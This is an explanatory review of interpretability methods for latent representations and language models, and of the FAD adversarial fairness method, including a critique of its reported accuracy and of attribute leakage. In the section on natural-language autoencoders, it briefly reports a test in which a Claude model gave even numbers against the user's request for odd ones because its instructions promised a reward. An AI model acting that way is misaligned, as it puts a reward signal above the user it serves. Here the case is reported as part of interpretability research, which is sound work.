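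β-VAE does appear in the picture comparisons, where the researchers varied one latent variable, held the others fixed and looked at the images that came out. On MNIST, changing the digit variable produced all ten digits at nearly constant thickness, and ILVM held the thickness steadier than JLVM. On SVHN and Chairs, JLVM produced the widest range of lighting, saturation, azimuth and width, with ILVM second. A further plot shows a small medical dataset with three diagnoses (healthy, myopathic and neurogenic) in two latent dimensions. ILVM and JLVM separate the diagnoses better than a plain VAE, but they had the diagnoses as side information and the VAE did not.

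The researchers judged all these pictures themselves and tested no other people. A small study could have asked participants to predict what moving a slider for the thickness variable would do, then compared their answers with those for a slider from an ordinary VAE. Weller had recommended a similar test a year earlier, in which people predict a system's output.

### Fifty labels at a time, and one hidden layer

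The active learning experiment tests whether ILVM learns faster when the mutual-information rule picks the examples to label. On MNIST and SVHN, Adel and colleagues compared the rule with random choice and with choice by total entropy. They added 50 labels at a time and recomputed the interpretability score on the same test set after each addition. They present the results as curves and don't state a margin in the text. Nobody can apply the mutual-information rule as printed, because its second term depends on the missing label, and the printed entropy formula gives every example the same value. The code must have computed something else in both cases, and anyone repeating the experiment has to guess what.

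The paper's title also covers discriminative models, which classify inputs rather than generate them, but the evidence for these is one figure. Adel and colleagues trained a network on rotated MNIST digits and applied ILVM to a hidden layer, with orientation as the side information. The figure shows three digits, the second and third at a similar angle. Plots of the original hidden layer for those two look hardly alike, while plots of $z^*$ have visible similarities. They call the result preliminary and the start of a fuller set of experiments. They report no score for the layer before and after ILVM, and no classification accuracy. Some resemblance was to be expected because ILVM had trained on orientation labels, so the figure shows little more than that the method runs on a classifier.

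### Readable is not the same as used

Even a perfect score on that hidden layer would not show whether the classifier uses orientation. An attribute is *readable* if a simple predictor can recover it from the representation, and *used* if changing it in the representation changes the output. Suppose a classifier's representation has two entries, one for how much the digit looks like a 3 and one for thickness, and the classifier answers "3" whenever the first entry is positive. Thickness is perfectly readable from the second entry, but the classifier ignores it, so an auditor who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that thickness affects the output.

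Testing whether a model uses a factor requires changing that factor and seeing whether the model's output changes. Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and Björn Ommer did this in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, which developed a similar idea to ILVM's without citing it. They trained a classifier to recognise randomly coloured digits, which it did with about 97% accuracy, and took the 64 numbers it computes just before its final answer. An invertible network converted these into a digit factor, a colour factor and a remainder. The researchers then changed one factor in many small random steps, converted each result back and ran the rest of the classifier on it. The answers changed with the digit factor but hardly with the colour factor, even though the researchers' rough estimate, based on correlations, assigned 11 of the 64 dimensions to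 colour. The same kind of test showed that a larger network that classifies animal faces was sensitive to roundness but not to greyness.

ILVM could support the same experiment if its flow were deterministic and the same for every example, so that an edited $z^*$ would have an exact counterpart in $z$. The experiment also depends on the factor representing what its name suggests. When Esser and colleagues made faces more bearded, the apparent gender changed in three of the four examples they show, because beards and gender are correlated in the photographs.

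### What a very flexible lens can prove

Another worry is that the interpretability may come from the lens itself. In the earlier hand calculation, one flow step made thickness a single coordinate of $z^*$, but the relationship between $z$ and thickness stayed as curved as before. A linear predictor on top of a flow is a nonlinear predictor of $z$, so ILVM meets its own definition of interpretability partly by moving the complexity into the lens.

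In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction, a method for showing that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher passes the hidden representation through an invertible map, replaces the part that supposedly stores one of the algorithm's variables with the same part from another input, maps the result back and runs the rest of the network. The swap succeeds if the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap. They prove that for any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions, some invertible map gives a perfect match. The main conditions are that each layer keeps the inputs distinct, that each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network solves the task. A successful match therefore provides no information about the network when any invertible map is allowed.

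The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. The language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible maps reached 100% success on models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small models that never learn the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only once a model had been fully trained. But on a simpler task, flexible maps stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms, probably because they were too small.

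Sutter and colleagues discuss such maps in general, so applying their result to ILVM is an inference. ILVM's flow is also a nonlinear, invertible map that is trained to fit the answer the researcher hopes to find. If $z$ keeps every image distinct, a powerful enough flow could compute orientation from it even if the classifier never computed it. Testing on new images rules out memorising, but not this possibility. Planar flows with few steps are fairly weak, which reduces the risk somewhat. A simple control would be to run ILVM on an untrained copy of the network too, and to report how the score rises with the number of steps. If the untrained copy scores as well as the trained one, the score is due to the flow rather than to anything the classifier learned.

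The coloured-digit experiment also relies on a nonlinear invertible map, but this criticism applies less to it. Esser and colleagues fitted their map to pairs of images that share a concept, without using the classifier's answers, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to produce the right answers after each swap.

### Concept layers and their side channels

Weller returned to the subject in 2021 with two studies of concept-based models. The best-known kind is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, from an image and then predicts the answer from those concepts.

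*Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021, with Weller as the last author) compared such models with VAEs that learn from pairs of images differing in only a few concepts. On two datasets of computer-generated shapes, both approaches needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before they predicted concepts with more than 60% accuracy on average. The study cites the 2018 paper but doesn't test ILVM or JLVM, so the figure does not apply directly to them. It suggests, though, that "limited side information" can mean a lot of labelling.

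Two other findings bear on the 2018 results. The VAEs learned "loud" concepts, which change many pixels, at the expense of quiet ones, because loud concepts matter more for rebuilding the image. JLVM also has to rebuild the image, so it may share this bias, although its label term works against it. The SVHN attributes, lighting and saturation, are very loud because they change nearly every pixel. Kazhdan and colleagues also tested a method that, like ILVM, extracts concepts from an already trained classifier. It was less accurate on concepts that mattered less to the classifier's task.

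In the second study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, again with Weller as last author, tested whether a concept layer contains only concepts. They trained models to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays through a single concept at a time. One concept alone should predict the grade poorly, and using its true value gave typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Yet a model that learned the concept and the grade jointly had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, because it had passed extra information about the grade through a number that was supposed to represent only the concept.

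This is possible because the model represents a concept that has only a few values as a continuous number. If anything above zero means "bone spur present", the difference between 0.3 and 0.7 can carry other information. Models that learned the two stages separately showed no such advantage. Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels influenced each concept in bird photographs and found that pixels across the entire bird influenced "wing pattern", though they acknowledge that the mapping methods may be at fault.

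Side channels can arise in JLVM too, because its variables must also help rebuild the image. The 2018 score would not detect these channels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component can predict a concept without encoding only that concept. It adds an information-bottleneck penalty to each component, which removes information irrelevant to that component's concept. JLVM's compression term applies to the whole representation and does not assign information to particular variables.

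### How researchers read current language models

The most important representations today are those of large language models, and nobody can list in advance all the attributes worth labelling in them. Researchers therefore mostly use methods that need no side information, and check them by measuring how well they reconstruct the original representations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People or language models then name each direction based on the texts that activate it.

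Reconstruction figures can make these methods look better than they are. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that accounted for 99.96% of the variance in its representations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, dominated by a few huge values. The autoencoders missed 33% of the remaining variance, which was only about 0.1% of the total. The directions that seemed most important were also the least stable. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match when the researchers retrained from a different random start. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards made the top 50 much more stable and cut the missed 33% by about a third.

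Natural language autoencoders use English descriptions in place of the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a Claude model to describe a representation and another to rebuild the representation from the description. The rebuilt versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variance. The descriptions were more reliable on broad themes than on specific details, and they often made errors such as naming a historical source that isn't in the text.

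The researchers also tested whether the model used the information in the descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbits in the description to mice, converted both versions back into representations, and added the difference between them to the model's own representation. The rhyme changed to match the edit about half the time. In another test, the user asked for odd numbers, but the model gave even ones because it had read in its instructions that even numbers would be rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The second test is better evidence that the model used the information, because the edit did not contain the new answer.

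In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that such edits show a causal connection, but not that they show the description is true. The edited representation might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way. They argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the representation. Bazzani and Mossing's results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) support this distinction. They trained such autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions revealed, among other things, the period of a prose passage or the method behind a mathematical answer. Performance on both rose during the first 100 training steps and then declined, even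 as reconstruction continued to improve.

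## Making a classifier fair with one network, and checking the result

The 2018 methods make chosen attributes easy to read from a representation, whereas FAD, the method in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019), makes race or gender hard to read. Deleting such an attribute from the input is not enough to make a classifier fair, so FAD trains the network to build a representation from which a second classifier cannot recover the attribute.

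### Training against a second classifier

The method changes an existing classifier in four steps:

1. Insert a new layer, $g$, just below the output layer. The numbers it computes, $x'=g(x)$, are the representation that training should clean.
2. Keep a label classifier, $f'$, that predicts the outcome $y$ from $x'$, such as whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Next to it, add a classifier $\phi'$ that predicts the sensitive attribute $s$ from the same $x'$.
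3. Train both classifiers in the ordinary way. Each has a loss, which is higher the worse its predictions are, and a gradient, the list of slopes that show how changing each setting would change the loss. Each classifier adjusts its own settings to lower its own loss.
4. Multiply the gradient by $-\beta$ where it passes from $\phi'$ down into $g$. This is *gradient reversal*. The layer now changes in the direction that makes $\phi'$ worse, while the ordinary gradient from $f'$ keeps $x'$ useful for predicting $y$.

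Without $f'$, the layer could achieve fairness by representing everyone as the same row of zeros. The weight $\beta$ sets the importance of fairness relative to accuracy, and the user chooses it by trying several values on held-out data.

Suppose one person in the data is a man ($s=1$) with a high income ($y=1$), and the representation is a single number, $x'=wx$, with $x=1$ and $w=1$. The income classifier multiplies $x'$ by 1, the gender classifier multiplies it by 2, and each converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. The first gives "high income" 73%, and the second gives "man" 88%. The slopes of the two losses with respect to $w$ are

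$$(0.731-1)\times1=-0.269\quad\text{and}\quad(0.881-1)\times2=-0.238.$$

Both slopes are negative, so both predictions would improve if $w$ grew. Ordinary training on income alone, with a step size of 1, would raise $w$ to 1.27. FAD subtracts $\beta$ times the second slope, which gives a total of $-0.269+0.238\beta$. With $\beta=0.8$ the total is −0.078, so $w$ rises only to 1.08. With $\beta=2$ it is +0.208, so $w$ falls to 0.79, which makes both the man's gender and his income harder to predict. Meanwhile, an ordinary training step raises the multiplier in $\phi'$ from 2 to 2.12. A real update averages such slopes over many people.

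In standard form, the objective is

$$\min_{g,f'}\;\max_{\phi'}\;\Big[L\big(f'(g(x)),y\big)-\beta\,L\big(\phi'(g(x)),s\big)\Big].$$

Because of the minus sign, maximizing over $\phi'$ minimizes its loss. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses the same form for a text classifier trained with gradient reversal.

Adel and colleagues instead print $L(f')-\beta\max_{\phi'}L(\phi')$, in which $\phi'$ maximises its own loss. A classifier can be wrong about everybody only if it can distinguish the groups, so this formula would reward $g$ for revealing the attribute. This is evidently a slip, since a caption in the same paper describes $\phi'$ as maximising its own accuracy. The paper also writes the reversed gradient as the one for $\phi'$'s own weights. A correct implementation of FAD updates those weights without reversal and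 reverses only the gradient passed to $g$.

### Two definitions of fairness

Suppose a program flags 60 of 100 black defendants and 52 of 100 white defendants as likely to reoffend. *Disparate impact* is the difference between these rates, $0.60-0.52=0.08$, whether or not the predictions were right.

*Disparate mistreatment* is a difference in error rates. Say that 50 people in each group did reoffend, and the program flagged 45 of them in each. It missed 10% of reoffenders in both groups, so the false negative rates are equal. But it also flagged 15 of the 50 black defendants who did not reoffend and only 7 of the 50 white ones. The false positive rates are 30% and 14%, a difference of 0.16. (The paper's formula for the measured gap, read literally, divides by all 100 people in each group and would give 0.08.)

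The objective above is meant to reduce disparate impact, because if $x'$ has the same distribution in both groups, so do the decisions based on it. To reduce disparate mistreatment, Adel and colleagues weight each person's term in the loss of $\phi'$ by the error of $f'$ on that person, so that $\phi'$ is trained mainly on people whom $f'$ gets wrong. These people's groups are hardest to predict when half of them come from each group, so the weighting favours equal numbers of errors. That gives equal error rates only if the groups are the same size.

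### More varied batches, and what the bound promises

Networks learn from small batches of examples. If the representation fools $\phi'$ on a narrow part of the data, training can stall before it does so on the rest, a problem called mode collapse. The variant FAD-MD (for "minibatch diversity") fills each batch with people who differ from each other. It starts with a few people chosen at random and a pool of candidates. A one-class support vector machine, which learns what a single set of examples looks like, scores each candidate by resemblance to the batch so far. FAD-MD adds the least similar candidate and repeats the process until the batch is full. This likely makes unusual people more common in training than in the real population.

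The paper also proves a generalization bound:

$$\mathrm{disc}(P_0,P_1)\le\mathrm{disc}(\hat P_0,\hat P_1)+\tfrac12(R_0+R_1)+2\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here disc is the largest difference between the two groups in how often two classifiers of a given type disagree. The left side is this difference in the whole population, and the first term on the right is the same difference in the training sample. $R_0$ and $R_1$ measure how flexible that type of classifier is. The last term shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows, and is about 0.06 at 95% confidence for the roughly 3,170 people in one of the paper's training sets. So if classifiers of a fairly simple type cannot separate the groups in a large sample, they probably cannot separate them in new data either. The bound does not rule out that more powerful classifiers could. $R_0$ and $R_1$ depend on the whole family of classifiers,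 not on the one that training selects, so training $f'$ to be accurate should not reduce them, although Adel and colleagues suggest that it does.

### The reported results

Adel and colleagues tested FAD on two datasets. COMPAS, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, describes criminal defendants assessed by a risk-scoring tool of the same name. They used 12 features of 5,278 defendants to predict reoffending within two years, with race (black or white) as the sensitive attribute. Adult comes from the 1994 US census. They used 14 features of 32,561 people to predict an income above 50,000 dollars, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They repeated each experiment on ten random splits, with 60% of the data for training, 20% for choosing $\beta$ and 20% for testing. They chose a $\beta$ of 0.3 for COMPAS and 0.8 for Adult.

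| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Disparate impact | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no fairness | 89.3% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| COMPAS, FAD | 88.4% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS, FAD-MD | 88.7% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adult, no fairness | 90.1% | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Adult, FAD | 88.6% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Adult, FAD-MD | 89.0% | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

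On these figures, FAD removes most of the unfairness while lowering accuracy by 0.9 points on COMPAS and 1.5 on Adult. FAD or FAD-MD had the best or joint best value in five of the six fairness comparisons with earlier methods. FAD-MD is slightly more accurate than FAD, but not consistently fairer.

### Can the figures be right?

COMPAS is hard to predict. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) got 67.1% accuracy from an ordinary network, 22 points less than Adel and colleagues. Adel and colleagues' own 2019 results table lists 66.8% and 69.0% for two other classifiers trained without fairness constraints. The gap is smaller on Adult, where *FFB* reports 85.4% and Adel and colleagues report 90.1%.

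Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the COMPAS results in *Ethical Adversaries* and reached such high accuracy only when classifying high-risk individuals. This probably means predicting who gets a high score from the COMPAS tool rather than who reoffends. If few people score that high, a program that never predicts "high risk" is already quite accurate. But Adel and colleagues describe the task of predicting reoffending, where 47% of people reoffended, so always predicting that someone won't reoffend is about 53% accurate. The 89.3% is therefore not credible as accuracy on the task they describe, and the small loss of accuracy from making the classifier fair on COMPAS is also in doubt.

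The disparate impact figure for Adult has a different problem, which is that it conflicts with the reported accuracy. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shares of men and women with high incomes in that data differ by 19.8 percentage points. If a classifier's positive rates for men and women differ by 71 points, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least $0.71-0.198=0.51$. Women are about a third of the dataset, so even if every error fell on them, about 17% of all predictions would be wrong. Accuracy could therefore not exceed 83%, but the table gives 90.1%.

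Perhaps the table shows one minus the ratio of the two rates instead of their difference. In Delobelle and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary network gave women positive predictions at 0.296 times the men's rate, and $1-0.296$ is about 0.70. The difference between the rates was only 0.17. If Adel and colleagues used the ratio, FAD's 0.14 means that women got positive predictions at 86% of the men's rate. That would still be a large improvement, but it wouldn't be comparable with the differences reported in other papers.

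### Race was still in the representation

A representation can still reveal the attribute when $\phi'$ scores low. Delobelle and colleagues measured this on COMPAS using AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen black defendant a higher "black" score than a randomly chosen white one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. After training with gradient reversal, the adversary scored 0.44, but a new one-layer classifier trained on the same representation scored 0.92. The same kind of classifier scored only 0.71 on the representation of a network trained without any fairness goal, so fairness training had made race easier to predict.

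The worked example shows how this can happen. If $w$ keeps falling until it is negative, $\phi'$ classifies the man as a woman. If the same happens for everybody, $\phi'$ is always wrong, but a new classifier that reads the sign the other way is always right. In principle, further training should make $\phi'$ reverse its predictions, and $g$ would then have to hide the attribute properly. In practice, if the adversary $\phi'$ is too simple or learns too slowly, $g$ can keep changing in ways that $\phi'$ fails to track. The adversary's score then shows only that $\phi'$ can't predict the attribute, and another classifier might still be able to.

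Although race can be read from the representation, the label classifier did not necessarily use it. In the same experiments, gradient reversal cut the difference in positive rates from 0.47 to 0.06. The remaining information about race matters most when someone reuses the representation for another task, since a new classifier could use it.

The test is strong evidence against trusting the adversary's score, but weaker evidence about FAD as published, because the two setups differed. Delobelle and colleagues used three hidden layers of 32 units, while the original had layers of 16 and 32 units followed by a 16-unit $g$. They trained their network to predict the COMPAS risk score and then split the score at 4, while the original predicted reoffending directly. The study's extended 2021 version gives the fairness weight in the leakage test as 50, compared with 0.3 in the original. The two weights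 are not on the same scale, because the loss for predicting a score differs from the loss for a yes-or-no label, but 50 was probably far too high. When Delobelle and colleagues tried 30 random settings for the extended version, many with weights above 50 did badly on both accuracy and fairness. The extended version did not change the AUCs or the main results.

Their version of gradient reversal also performed poorly overall. Accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 56.7% on COMPAS and from 83.9% to 61.2% on Adult, where always answering "low income" scores about 76%. They were promoting a rival method, which retrains the network on examples altered to fool it. They show a plot of its representation but report no AUC.

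Other researchers have seen the same kind of leak. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions got worse during training, yet a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attribute, though usually less as the fairness weight rose. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes adversarial removal of attribute information as often incomplete and sensitive to the adversary's capacity.

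Adel and colleagues also used a statistical test that doesn't rely on $\phi'$, maximum mean discrepancy, to check whether $x'$ has the same distribution in both groups. It detected a difference less often for FAD-MD than for FAD, but such a test can miss a difference that a trained classifier would find. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) offer a better procedure in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They freeze the representation, train five new classifiers of different kinds on separate data, and report the highest AUC. Anyone using FAD should do this, and run the same classifiers on the original network for comparison.

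### Stability, and a simpler alternative

According to the poster for the 2019 paper, using one network makes the adversarial training "much less tricky". It does avoid the work of coordinating separate networks, but $g$ and $\phi'$ are still trained toward opposite objectives. In a benchmark of 45,079 runs across many methods and datasets, Han and colleagues found adversarial debiasing unstable. Its results showed no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and changing the fairness weight did not reliably control the results, even though the benchmark used gradient reversal to make training more stable.

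They list the 2019 paper under adversarial debiasing, but their adversary takes the classifier's predictions as input, whereas $\phi'$ takes a hidden layer. LAFTR, another method in the benchmark, has an adversary that uses the representation, and its fairness was the steadiest during training. The finding therefore may not hold for FAD, but it is a reason to run FAD with several random starts. In Shkabrii and colleagues' tests on Adult, adversarial debiasing cut the difference in positive rates from 19.4 to 6.1 points on average over five runs, but the standard deviation was 5.7, the largest of the nine methods, so a single run could be misleading.

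Retraining the classifier may not be necessary. In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, Eberhard, Sharma and colleagues (2025) keep the finished model unchanged and train a second model to correct its outputs. The correction should be small, but large enough that an adversary cannot predict the group from the corrected output. They compared this with adversarial debiasing, using decision trees instead of neural networks, and tuned both methods until the groups had about equal rates of favourable predictions. On COMPAS, accuracy was 65.84% with the correction, 65.88% with adversarial debiasing and 66.29% with neither. On Adult, the figures were 77.95%, 78.02% and 80.36%.

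The correction needs no access to the model's internals and no true labels, so it is the easier choice for someone who only wants equal decision rates. It doesn't change the representation, so FAD's approach is still useful when other people will build on that representation.

### When removing the attribute does harm

A classifier can have equal decision rates for two groups but unequal error rates. Suppose 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes, and a classifier predicts "high income" for 20 of each, so disparate impact is zero. The classifier must then miss at least 10 of the 30 high-earning men and wrongly predict "high income" for at least 10 women.

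Parikh and colleagues show that this follows whenever outcomes differ between groups and the representation contains no information about the group. They tested it with a method based on normalizing flows, which removed more group information than the alternatives. For one test, they dropped half of the high-earning women from the Adult dataset to widen the difference in outcomes. Removing gender information then cut the gap in decision rates from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40, and the classifier's AUC for predicting income fell from 0.89 to 0.79. On COMPAS, however, the error gap fell slightly, from 0.15 to 0.11.

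They got better results by removing only the differences between men and women with the same true outcome. On Adult, this brought the error gap down to 0.08 and kept the AUC at 0.86, though a gap of 0.17 in decision rates remained. FAD could do something similar by also giving the adversary $\phi'$ the true label during training. Then $g$ would only have to remove information about gender that the label doesn't already provide.
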